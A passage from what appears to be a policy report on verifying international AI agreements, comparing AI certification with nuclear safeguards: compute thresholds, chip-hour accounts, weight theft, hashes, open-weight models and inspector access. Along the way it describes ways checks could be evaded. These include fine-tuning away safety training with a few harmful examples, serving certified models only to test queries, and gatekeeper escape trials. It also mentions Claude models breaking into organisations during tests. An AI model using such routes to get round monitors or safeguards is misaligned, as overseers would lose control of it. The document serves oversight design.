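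Automatic triggers remove the need for an accuser but produce false alarms. If 1% of 2,000 data centres gave a false alarm each week, inspectors would make about 1,040 needless visits a year, roughly a third of the number of field verifications the IAEA carries out annually. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but more violations would go undetected.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also acknowledge that inspectors would find it harder to judge whether an AI capability is dangerous than to detect a banned substance, and that they would have to revise their procedures every 6 to 24 months. Recruitment would be difficult too, because nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies earn $500,000 to $3 million. Paying 100 inspectors at the bottom of the industry range would cost $50 million a year. Governments could afford that,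 but the salaries would exceed the pay scales of international organisations.

### Which tools could support a certificate

Enforcing a certification rule requires knowing whether anyone is using a model without a certificate and whether the safety case behind each certificate is true. The tools that are easiest to borrow help mainly with the first question.

| Tool | Whose cooperation it needs | Use under a certification rule |
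|---|---|---|
| Open-source database | Nobody's | Background; can reveal a public release without a certificate |
| Satellite images | Nobody's | Background; show where large-scale training is possible |
| Voluntary reports | The developer's | Background, plus leads when an incident contradicts a safety case |
| Hardware inventories | A government that can compel reports | Indirect support; show which sites inspectors must cover |
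| Resident inspectors and staff interviews | The developer's and its government's | Direct support; test whether the developer does what the safety case describes |
| Challenge inspections | The state's, given in advance by treaty | Direct support; test a specific suspicion |

Published information can sometimes refute a safety case. If a developer argues that users cannot get instructions for a nerve agent from its model, an outside researcher can disprove the claim by getting them once and reporting it. Years without such a report would not confirm the claim, because few outsiders may have tried and those who succeeded may have kept quiet.

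Confirmation requires much more access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out four levels of assurance. Even the second takes months, gives auditors unredacted safety cases, samples of training logs and interviews with staff, and lets them examine a model with its protections removed. Only the fourth, continuous verification designed to detect active deception, counts as "treaty-grade". None of Krawec's three cases comes close to the second level. *Trust but Quantify* expects AI agreements to settle for reporting and triggered checks, because deep access to systems and training data is much harder to obtain and justify. If so, states would know fairly well who is building large models but little about whether those models deserve their certificates.

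But governments can get the more revealing tools before there is a treaty. Scher notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978 under national law. Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with government oversight of AI laboratories while states prepare an international inspectorate. Resident inspectors at an AI company could check a safety case against daily practice, but a rival government would still have to decide whether to believe the inspectors.

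## Whether AI has a quantity that inspectors can count

Plutonium is well suited to accounting. It is scarce, because making it takes a reactor and a reprocessing plant. Inspectors can weigh it with a known error, and the danger depends on the weight, since 8 kg may be enough for a bomb and 8 g is not. Amounts in different places can also be added together, so two stores of 4 kg hold as much as one store of 8 kg. An AI inspectorate would want a quantity with the same properties. The candidates are chips, electricity, training compute, the number of models and some measure of what the models can do.

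### Chips, electricity and operations

Chips are the best candidate on scarcity and measurement, since few factories make the advanced ones and inspectors can count them without measurement error. Inspectors would still need a common unit to add up different kinds of chips. The IAEA has the same problem with uranium, and INFCIRC/153 handles it with a unit called the effective kilogram. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For enriched uranium, the rule multiplies the weight by the square of the enrichment, so 25 kg at 20% also counts as one. For chips, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) suggests converting everything to H100-equivalents and having each company publish its conversion ratios.

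A chip count shows what a data centre could do, but the danger depends on how its owner uses it. Electricity consumption reflects actual use a little better, because idle chips draw less power. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates coarse power monitoring as ready to use, since large sites already have meters. Training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kWh a day, a steady 150 kW. But electricity isn't scarce, and inspectors cannot tell AI training from a climate simulation by reading a meter. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise false alarms. Power monitoring is better as a check on a declaration than as a standalone account.

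Training compute is the quantity most rules use. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The United States chose 10^26 for its 2023 executive order, which has since been revoked. Belfield describes 10^26 as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny.

Operations are harder to count than chips. Ansari points out that governments have so far relied on developers' own figures, without an independent technical check. Outsiders' estimates are a poor substitute. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that public estimates of the compute behind Anthropic's Claude models have typically been too high. The chips themselves could record the number of operations. H100s already contain counters, but the manufacturer designed these for debugging, and a determined owner could probably tamper with them. Ansari cites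 estimates that a secure meter would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

### A significant quantity of compute

Suppose that an agreement set its "significant quantity" at 10^26 operations. An H100 running at 40% of its peak does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, and 100 days is 8.64 million seconds. The number of chips needed to finish in that time is

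10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000

With cooling, they would draw about 29 megawatts, nearly 200 times as much as BLOOM and well above the 10 megawatts at which satellites reliably find a site.

But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, the same capability would need 1/36 of the compute after two years, or about 800 chips running for 100 days. Those chips would draw less than a megawatt, so their power use could pass for that of a factory or a hospital.

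The estimate comes from combining 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. Ho and colleagues then relate a model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the developer's methods. Comparing models of different sizes within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, where each family used a single training recipe, gave an average k of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a fixed C therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

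That figure is very uncertain, mainly because k is uncertain. The LLaMA 2 models imply a factor of 4, the LLaMA 3.1 models imply a factor of 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips needed today | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29,000 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 3-fold | 29,000 | 9,600 | 3,200 |
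| 6-fold | 29,000 | 4,800 | 800 |
| 50-fold | 29,000 | 580 | 12 |

The table assumes that the developer uses the same type of chip throughout, keeps the chips equally busy and knows the best current methods, some of which companies keep secret. It also assumes that better methods help small training runs as much as large ones, which may be wrong. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little at small scale but much more at large scale. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test this. If the effect is strong, someone with a small hidden cluster would need more than 800 chips.

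Nuclear inspectors do not have this problem, because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. The Nagasaki bomb of 1945 contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and although a skilled designer can use less, no design has reduced the amount to grams. Kamel (2024), in *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, concludes that a significant quantity of compute "will always be a moving target". If the sixfold rate continued, in less than six years a single H100 could do the training in 100 days. That extrapolates an uncertain trend a long way, but *The Closing Window* predicts that control through compute will become infeasible if one consumer chip is ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

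### The cost of lowering the threshold

Compute thresholds are already becoming less reliable. Kaplan reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. A rule with a threshold of 10^26 would not have covered them.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this really bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied there that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. If Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and methods have since become three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10^26 to match it. Both of Nesov's figures are guesses. Nesov's calculation also shows that "operation" needs a definition, because chips work faster on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones. The gain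 was usually about twofold on older chips and is 4.4-fold on Nvidia's Rubin. A threshold that didn't specify the type of arithmetic would treat the same training time very differently.

Nesov's general point is sound. A developer with the best methods and 29,000 chips should still beat one with the same methods and 800, so a compute threshold would tend to catch a new danger where it first appears. A cap on compute would also slow progress but not stop it. The leading models gained 0.55 units a year on the scale used by Ho and colleagues, who estimate that better methods alone would have added about 0.3 (plausibly 0.1 to 0.5) if compute had stayed the same.

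The other reply is that states can lower the threshold. Baker suggested this in 2023, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes giving regulators the power to revise thresholds quickly. At the sixfold rate, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two.

Each reduction means more organisations can afford enough chips. At $30,000 a chip, 29,000 chips cost $870 million, which few organisations can spend, but 800 cost $24 million. The 3.36 million chips that Epoch AI could not trace to a major owner would be enough for about 116 clusters of the larger size or nearly 4,200 of the smaller. A lower threshold would also catch harmless projects, since different kinds of model use vastly different amounts of compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes this variation and advises against using training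 compute alone.

Regulators also face pressure to raise thresholds. Ansari cites a recommendation that the EU move from 10^25 to 10^26, and notes that the compute used for leading models has doubled about every six months. A threshold meant to cover only the leading developers has to rise as those developers use more compute, but one meant to cover a fixed level of danger has to fall. The parties to an agreement would have to choose between these aims before inspectors could know whom to inspect.

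Training thresholds do not cover what happens after training. Users can get better results from a finished model by using more compute when they run it, a step developers call inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing rules and finds that none attaches a duty to inference.

### What the chips did with their time

An account of chip-hours would cover both training and inference. Unlike capability, chip-hours do balance:

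number of chips × hours in the period = hours of work + idle hours

Over two weeks, 100,000 chips provide 33.6 million chip-hours, and a company's logs should cover all of them. Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, the company records each job with its owner, chip type and time, and for most jobs the model or data involved. It then sorts the jobs by purpose and publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. In their example, research that improves capabilities takes 64% of the compute, serving customers takes 19% and idle chips account for 7%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a similar disclosure, with independent evaluators working inside the company.

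A company that wanted to cheat would record forbidden training as serving customers, and the total in these accounts would still be right. The auditor therefore has to check the labels, some of which are debatable. Dean and Larsen, for example, admit that they cannot precisely define research that improves capabilities. Software can help by recognising training from its pattern of power and network use. Ansari reports 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, but nobody has systematically tested such software against people trying to fool it.

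Dean and Larsen think their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown, but argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even under significant pressure to cheat. For a company with a million H100-equivalents, 6% is the output of 60,000 chips, enough for two training runs of 10^26 operations every 100 days. Inspectors can count chips as easily as fuel assemblies, but chip-hours, like the plutonium in a reprocessing plant, can only be measured with some error. AI inspectors would therefore need an equivalent of the seals and cameras that back up the accounts at those plants.

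### Counting models or measuring them

Inspectors could count models instead, but the number of models is a poor measure of danger. A hundred translation models may matter less than one that can break into a power grid. Models also aren't scarce, because anyone with the weights can copy them. It is also unclear whether a lightly retrained version counts as a new model.

Capability is much closer to what governments fear. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes measuring it by log-perplexity, also called loss, which developers already use. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its log-perplexity is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Lower is better, and a model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would score 0.69. Pachocki,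 OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, and wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until they can monitor AI behaviour better.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose −ln p adds up to 700 over a document. A company that splits the document into 1,000 tokens gets a score of 0.70, and one that splits it into 1,200 gets 0.58, even though their models predict the text equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, and OpenAI staff replied that the adjustment was easy.

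Deliberate manipulation is a harder problem. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on perplexity would be better than none.

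Perplexity also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's figure hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports, from Kaplan's data, that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. Conversely, Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025, but according to Radar Digital, measures of capability did not speed up to match.

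Even a perfect measure of capability would be more like temperature than weight, because the scores of separate models could not be added together, just as combining two pans of water at 50 degrees does not make one at 100. Inspectors could set a limit for each model and test against it, but they could not calculate a national total or look for a missing amount.

### Why certificates do not add up

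A certificate is even less like a quantity, because it records a yes-or-no judgement about one model. Suppose a country starts the year with 12 certified models, certifies five more and withdraws two certificates. Inspectors should then find 15 certified models, and if they do, the register is correct. But the country may also have a sixteenth model that nobody submitted for certification, and that model would not change any number in the register.

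Plutonium accounts can reveal a theft because matter is conserved. Training a secret AI model, by contrast, does not reduce the number of certified models or use up chips, so nothing would be missing from an inventory of either.

The risks of certified models can be added, at least roughly. If a regulator certifies every model whose yearly chance of causing a disaster is below one in ten million, a thousand models at that limit could together carry a yearly risk of about one in ten thousand, though a shared flaw could make them fail together. States could in principle set a total and divide it among themselves like a quota. But the figure for each model would come from its safety case, so two regulators could reach very different totals for the same models.

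Certificates would be more useful if inspectors tied them to the chip-hour account, which does balance. Every large training run in the chip-hour logs would have to end in a certificate, a rejection or a record that the developer had deleted the result. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million H100-hours, so inspectors would have something to investigate if the logs showed such a run with no matching outcome. The register would then be as reliable as the chip-hour account, including any errors in that account.

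### Evidence that would settle the question

Researchers disagree about compute thresholds partly because they lack data. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some experts favour thresholds, some oppose them and others would accept them only alongside other measures.

The most useful evidence would be a yearly measurement of the least compute needed to produce a specific dangerous ability. A government institute could train models of several sizes with the best methods it knows and record the smallest that passes a fixed test, such as breaking into a practice network. This would measure the dangerous ability directly, rather than through an average across 38 benchmarks, and would show whether improvements carry over to small training runs. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, the 29,000-chip cluster shrinks in about seven months to below 10,000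 chips, the size that satellites reliably find. If it falls twofold a year, this takes a year and a half. The institute would also need companies' unpublished methods, or it would overestimate the compute needed.

Chip-hour accounts need to be tested against deliberate cheating. A company could have one team hide training runs of various sizes in its logs while auditors who don't know the dates look for them. After enough trials, the auditors could state the smallest run they find 95% of the time, just as nuclear inspectors can for a loss of plutonium. If that run is smaller than the one needed to train a dangerous model, inspectors could use chip-hours for AI much as they use kilograms for plutonium. If it is larger, lowering the threshold as the compute needed falls won't help, because the auditors would not reliably find the newly forbidden runs.

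## Whether a certificate can follow a model that is copied or replaced

A certificate describes one set of weights on the day somebody examined it. The developer can copy those weights to another building within an hour and will probably replace them within months. Nuclear inspectors rarely face either problem, because nobody can duplicate a fuel assembly and plants change slowly.

### A theft that leaves the books balanced

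Suppose that a developer keeps its certified weights as a single file in one data centre. The year begins with one copy, the developer declares none in and none out, and inspectors find one copy at the end. The nuclear formula gives

MUF = (1 + 0) − (0 + 1) = 0

Where operators count nuclear material as separate items, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero and any other figure needs investigating, according to the US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for*. A zero is reassuring for fuel assemblies because an assembly in the store cannot also be somewhere else. But if an employee copied a model file and sold the copy, MUF would still be zero because the original would remain in place.

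Inspectors would still catch a careless cheat from the accounts. If the books list 12 copies on a company's servers and inspectors find 13, material unaccounted for (MUF) is −1 and the company has to explain the extra file. But the calculation would not include a copy kept outside the declared sites.

Copying is also quick. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At one byte per parameter, the file would be 3 terabytes. It would fit on one hard drive, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send it in 40 minutes. About 40 H100 chips have enough memory to hold the model, whereas a training run of 10^26 operations takes 29,000 H100s for 100 days.

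A thief who already had the chips could run a stolen model the same day, whereas even plutonium metal has a conversion time of seven to ten days. An inspector who visited once a month would therefore nearly always discover the theft too late to prevent the model's use. Inspectors who recover 8 kg of stolen plutonium can weigh it to confirm they have it all, but even if they caught a model thief, seizing the file would not show how many other copies exist.

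### Guarding the places where weights run

Since inspectors cannot account for copies, they would have to control where the weights are stored and used. Scher and Thiergart set two conditions for overseeing a model in use: inspectors must know of every running copy, and every known copy must have the agreed protections. They think the most promising approach is to keep the weights in a few closely monitored data centres. This is closer to containment and surveillance in nuclear safeguards than to accountancy.

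A narrow network connection could help keep a model from being copied out of a data centre. Scher and Thiergart discuss limiting the data that can enter or leave a group of, for example, 128 chips, so that the group can answer users in text but cannot usefully join a training run spread over several sites. The limit would also slow down the theft of a model. At 10 megabits per second, a group could send out roughly 300,000 tokens of text a second, but a 3-terabyte file would take 28 days. However, a data centre with 1,000 such groups could send a different piece of the file through each and finish in 40 minutes. Inspectors at a large site would therefore have to examine the outgoing traffic as well as limit it. They would also have to make sure that nobody carried the file out on a hard drive.

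These protections have to work against the developer and its own government, whereas ordinary security is mainly meant to keep outsiders out. Scher and Thiergart suggest that states might have to cooperate to secure each other's data centres. That would be difficult for rivals, because they would be helping to protect the models they most want to steal.

A developer could extend control beyond a few buildings by encrypting the weights so that only certain chips can read them, although this fails if someone extracts the key from a chip. Scher and Thiergart also raise a more speculative possibility, in which one layer of the model runs only in a monitored data centre and every copy elsewhere has to send its calculations there. Inspectors would then see all use of the model, but only if nobody could reconstruct the missing layer.

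### Identifying the model that is running

A certificate must specify exactly which model it covers, and it can do this with a cryptographic hash, a short string that a public formula computes from a file. SHA-256, a common formula, produces 256 bits, written as 64 characters, whatever the size of the file. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing one of the model's 3 trillion weights changes about half the bits of the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The developer can publish the hash without revealing the weights.

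A protected area of the chip, called a trusted execution environment, checks a running model by computing the hash of the weights and of the program that runs them. It signs the hash with a secret key built into the chip, and an inspector compares the signed hash with the certificate. Scher and Thiergart propose doing this at training, testing and deployment. Inspectors could link the hash to the declared training run by repeating part of the run and checking that they get the same weights.

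In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected the technology to be ready in one to four years, but doubted that existing AI chips could withstand an attack by a state. An operator that extracted the secret key could sign a false report for any model. Inspectors could also ask the public version of the model the original test questions and check whether its answers were similar. This requires no special hardware, but a dishonest developer could recognise the questions and send them to the certified model while giving other users a different one.

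Hashes are useful when an operator wants to prove which model it is running, but they are almost useless for finding stolen copies, because a thief can change one unimportant number in the model and the hash will no longer match. They also don't show how much a model has changed. Fine-tuning (training a finished model a little further) produces a new hash whether it corrects the model's spelling or removes its refusal to help make a nerve agent.

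Scher and Thiergart suggest a secure audit trail, which would record every change to a model and which nobody could alter without detection. A developer could use it to show that one model is a copy of another with only a few modifications. This matters because developers often change a model after outside testers examine it and before customers receive it. A treaty could limit how much they change it.

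The amount a model has changed is a poor guide to how dangerous it has become. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples compromised a model's safety training for less than $0.20. The method worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo even though its weights were secret, because OpenAI sold fine-tuning as a service. A limit on changes strict enough to prevent this would also rule out nearly every useful update. Gomes notes the same gap in European guidelines, which make someone who modifies a model responsible for it as a provider only if the modification is significant.

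### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, and anyone can run or retrain it. Guarding data centres does nothing to control such a model. According to Gomes, the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, many of them altered versions of others.

Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched each leading open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap was 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November, and it grew by one day each day after that. Several earlier flagship open-weight models were two to six months behind at release.

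Other measurements give a longer lag. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4–6 months on tests whose questions were public and 8–10 months on private ones, which suggests that public tests overstate open models' abilities. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. An inspectorate that examined models inside the companies could therefore have more than three months' warning before anyone could download an equally capable one.

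A certificate for an open-weight model would have to cover anything that someone who downloads the model might do with it. The model's safeguards would add little to the safety case because users can remove them, so the developer would have to argue that the model is incapable of serious harm even after retraining. A certificate can also lapse if researchers discover a new way to draw out dangerous abilities. The developer of a closed model can then switch it off, but every downloaded copy of an open-weight model would keep working after its certificate was withdrawn.

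An agreement could require certification before a model is published, but that would be the only chance to check it. Gomes warns that restricting access without offering an alternative would push users towards unmonitored suppliers and leave poorer countries more dependent on foreign ones. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs. Gomes would instead have the chips report what they are running and limit the computing available to unapproved work, under an institution with a role like the IAEA's. This might bring downloaded models under some control in new data centres, but not on the millions of chips already sold without such mechanisms or on home computers that can run smaller models.

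### Four models in seven weeks

Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026. It was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The first of the four, Gemini 4 Argon, came out on 30 September (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026), so the average gap between releases was about 16 days.

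Suppose each model needed a certificate before release and certification took 90 days, a reasonable guess since even the second of the four levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* takes months. Neon would reach the public on 16 February 2027. A company that submitted a model every twelve days would have seven or eight under review at once, and six such companies would have about 45.

A 90-day wait is about as long as Raschka's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. If open-weight developers stayed outside the agreement and kept up their pace, a free model of similar ability would appear at about the same time as each certified one. Companies would then have little commercial reason to stay in the agreement. But open-weight developers might slow down too if they learn partly from closed models' answers, a practice called distillation.

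A company that released one model every twelve days would release two or three within the shortest nuclear timeliness goal, one month, and 30 within the longest, a year. Nuclear plants hardly change over the same periods. A power reactor can run for 40 years or more on essentially one design, which the IAEA rechecks from time to time. Operators replace some of the fuel every year or two, but the new assemblies are usually of a familiar type, so inspectors can keep using the same approach.

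Some AI releases may be similarly routine. Neon scored only one point more than its predecessor, Gemini 4 Carbon, on Artificial Analysis's intelligence index. But one dangerous ability can improve a great deal while the overall score barely changes, so examiners could not use that score to decide which models to approve with little scrutiny.

Google also released some of these models in stages. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Carbon, like Argon, went first to selected users. An agreement could require a provisional certificate for a limited release and a full one before public release. That would give examiners time, although the selected users might include the people most able to misuse the model.

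### Changes that leave the weights alone

A model's behaviour also depends on the software around it. Neon has four effort settings, which control how much work it does on a task. On GDP.pdf, one of Artificial Analysis's tests of visual reasoning, the same weights scored 33.4% at the second-highest setting and 28.0% at the highest. For coding, Artificial Analysis tests each model together with a program that lets it work with files and commands, so the score is for the combination.

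| Change | Hash of the weights | Possible effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy at another site | Same | None from copying, but the new site may lack filters |
| Conversion to a more compact number format | Different | Usually slight |
| Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples | Different | The model may stop refusing dangerous requests |
| Different effort setting | Same | Better or worse results |
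| New tools, such as email or web access | Same | New ways to affect the outside world |
| New standing instructions | Same | Different aims and limits |

A hash of the weights would have matched throughout the incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations, because the fault was in the test environment's internet connection. Scher and Thiergart would have the hash also cover the program that runs the model. Inspectors could add the instructions, settings and list of tools, so that any change to them would show. But a company may change these every day, and no hash can cover the web pages and emails a model reads while it works.

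Inspectors cannot examine every combination of settings, because four effort levels and ten tools that users can switch on or off already produce 4,096. A certificate would instead have to state limits, for example that the model may read web pages but not send email, and inspectors would check that the software enforced them.

### Certifying what changes less often

One remedy is to certify the gatekeeper (the component that checks a model's actions before they take effect) or the data centre, and let the developer change the model behind it. The certificate would then last as long as the gatekeeper or the data centre's security did. Whether this works depends on the argument in the safety case. A developer who argues that a model is incapable of serious harm has to make the argument again for every stronger model. An argument that filters and monitoring will contain the model can still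 hold after the model is replaced, as long as the new one is no better at getting past them.

That condition becomes harder to meet as models improve. Scher and Thiergart expect many of the mechanisms they describe to fail against far more capable AI, and those built into chips are slow to replace. A certified gate also doesn't prevent harm from outputs it is meant to allow, such as persuasive text, or from a stolen copy running elsewhere.

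To test the remedy, a developer could put a series of models behind the same gate without telling the gate's operators which ones researchers had trained to escape. If 300 independent attempts all failed, the success rate for attacks of that kind would be below 1% with 95% confidence. Evaluators would have to repeat the trial with each big advance in capability, but not with each release.

Certifying a family of models is closer to the way inspectors treat reactor fuel. A certificate could cover a base model and every version derived from it within stated limits on extra training, tools and test scores. An audit trail would show which models belonged to the family. Ancestry alone is not enough, because a family certificate without limits on ability would have automatically covered Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot made that model by further training Kimi K3, which it had released in July, and Franzen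 reports particularly large improvements in work that involves repeated coding and debugging.

Feakins and colleagues criticize fixed limits. They object to a suggestion that regulators turn safety-case arguments into rigid standards, because they value how the argument can fit a particular system and setting. A family certificate gives up some of that flexibility for speed. It can also miss small but dangerous changes, so every version would still need a short test of its refusals and most worrying abilities.

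Teams of researchers could check whether the limits were tight enough by retraining a certified model within them, with half the teams trying to make it dangerous. Evaluators would give each version the short test and then a full examination. If even one version passed the short test but proved dangerous in the full examination, the limits would be too loose or the short test too weak.

### Keeping the evidence up to date

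Feakins and colleagues cite an old complaint in safety engineering about "shelf-ware", safety cases that nobody opens again once the system is in use. They prefer a living safety case, in which a developer that changed a model would identify which claims the change affected and renew the evidence for them. For example, adding a web browser might undermine the claim that the model cannot contact outside systems but leave the evidence about its knowledge of chemistry intact.

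Deciding who checks the revisions is difficult. If the developer decides which claims a change affects, it can overlook an inconvenient claim, but a foreign government that has to approve each revision has only about twelve days before the next model arrives. Several small changes, each harmless alone, may also add up to a dangerous one. Developers would therefore have to redo the whole case from time to time, perhaps once a year, just as nuclear operators periodically take a complete inventory.

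A regulator could measure how well reviewers catch unsafe updates by planting some among real ones. The reviewers would know that some updates were unsafe but not which, and the regulator would record how many they caught and how long they took. A second group would examine the same models from scratch. If the first group missed faults that the second found, its reviews were too superficial.

Computers can check a formal proof much faster than people can review a safety case. A developer could set its software to block any new version that lacks a valid proof, and the check would take minutes and need no committee. This would work for a gatekeeper's code but not yet for the weights of a large model.

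Checking a proof, however quickly, would not reveal a false assumption about the equipment, like the one in the Claude tests. A fair trial would follow ten successive releases of a real product. The developer would have to supply a new proof for each without delaying the release, and testers would secretly violate one of the physical assumptions in some releases. The system would pass only if its sensors or inspectors detected these violations.

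### Slowing the releases

States could also give examiners more time by limiting how often companies release models. If each developer could submit only one model every 90 days, examiners would examine one of its models at a time instead of seven or eight, and about four a year instead of 30. MIRI thinks evaluators might catch up with AI's abilities if an agreement slowed progress at the frontier.

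A limit on releases would be easy to check, since a public release is hard to hide, but it would not by itself slow progress. Companies could keep training stronger models and using them internally, and each public release might then be a bigger jump that is harder to examine. Users would also wait longer for harmless improvements such as lower costs. Neon, at its second-highest setting, matched Carbon at less than half the cost per task, based on Carbon's standard price. To slow progress, states would have to limit training or internal use, which is much harder to verify. Open-weight developers outside the agreement could still keep publishing.

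Governments can test the value of the extra time before they negotiate a treaty. Two equally skilled teams could examine the same models, one for 12 days and the other for 90, without sharing their results. If the second team regularly found serious dangers that the first had missed, the delay would be worthwhile. If both teams found the same problems, evaluators would need better methods, and a slower release schedule would help only if they used the time to develop them.

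## What inspectors would need to see and what would be kept from them

Extra time would help examiners only if they could see the evidence, and most of the evidence about an advanced AI model is secret. Nuclear inspectors have dealt with secrecy from the start. They visit plants whose owners worry about industrial spies, and they sometimes come close to information that would help someone build a bomb.

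### How nuclear inspectors work near secrets

INFCIRC/153 requires the IAEA to protect the commercial and industrial secrets it learns. With narrow exceptions, the agency may not pass them to other states, and it may share them internally only with people who need them for safeguards. The Additional Protocol adds a formal confidentiality regime, with secrecy conditions for staff and procedures for dealing with leaks.

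The host state also controls much of what inspectors see. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that in nuclear arms control, the host's representatives have for decades accompanied inspectors at all times. Under managed access, the state can cover equipment, clear away papers or restrict the inspectors' route, as long as they can still make their checks. It can tell the IAEA in advance where it will want to do this.

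In the early 1980s, six countries with an interest in centrifuge technology agreed with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, on a compromise for inspecting centrifuge plants. Inspectors do most of their measuring outside the centrifuge hall, by weighing and sampling the cylinders of uranium that go in and come out. Several times a year, at no more than two hours' notice, they also walk through the hall, without looking inside the centrifuges, to check that nobody has rearranged the pipes to make weapons-grade uranium.

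A host can't simply cover up a secret that inspectors have to measure. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA studied how to check plutonium from dismantled warheads without revealing its classified shape and composition. They designed an "information barrier", in which a detector measured the plutonium inside a closed container, a sealed computer compared the reading with an agreed minimum, and the inspectors saw only a green or red light. The system never went into use. The main difficulty was assuring the host that the equipment would not leak the reading while also assuring the inspectors that it would not show green for an empty container.

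### What an AI inspector would ask for

An inspector checking whether a model's certificate is justified might want six things, and someone has a good reason to refuse each one.

| Evidence | What it would help to establish | Who would object, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Whether the tested model is the one in use, and whether it has hidden abilities | The developer and its government, because a full copy is the model itself |
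| Code | Whether training followed the approved plan and the filters work as described | The developer, because better methods let a competitor match it with less compute |
| Training records | What data and settings produced the model | The developer, its data suppliers and people whose personal details are in the data |
| Test results | Whether the model can do dangerous things | Security services, because the results may reveal a new means of attack or a weakness |
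| Safety case | Why the developer considers the risk acceptable | The developer's security staff, because the argument describes the defences and their gaps |
| Running system | Whether the certified model and its filters are really in use | Customers, including armed forces and intelligence agencies, because their requests pass through it |

Some of these objections are legal. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that privacy law restricts access to some datasets and that export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information. A company that opened its records to an international team could therefore break the law at home unless its government changed the rules first.

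The weights are the hardest thing to show inspectors, because reading the whole file amounts to taking the model. A copied weights file is ready to run on suitable chips. Touring a centrifuge hall doesn't give an inspector a centrifuge, and even stolen designs take time to use. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch centrifuge contractor in the 1970s, took designs home to Pakistan, but Pakistan still needed years to build a working plant.

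Inspectors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that knows them in advance can train the model to pass. They therefore want to run the tests without revealing the questions to the developer or the model to the inspectors, and both sides need to trust the result.

### Shavit's logged snapshots

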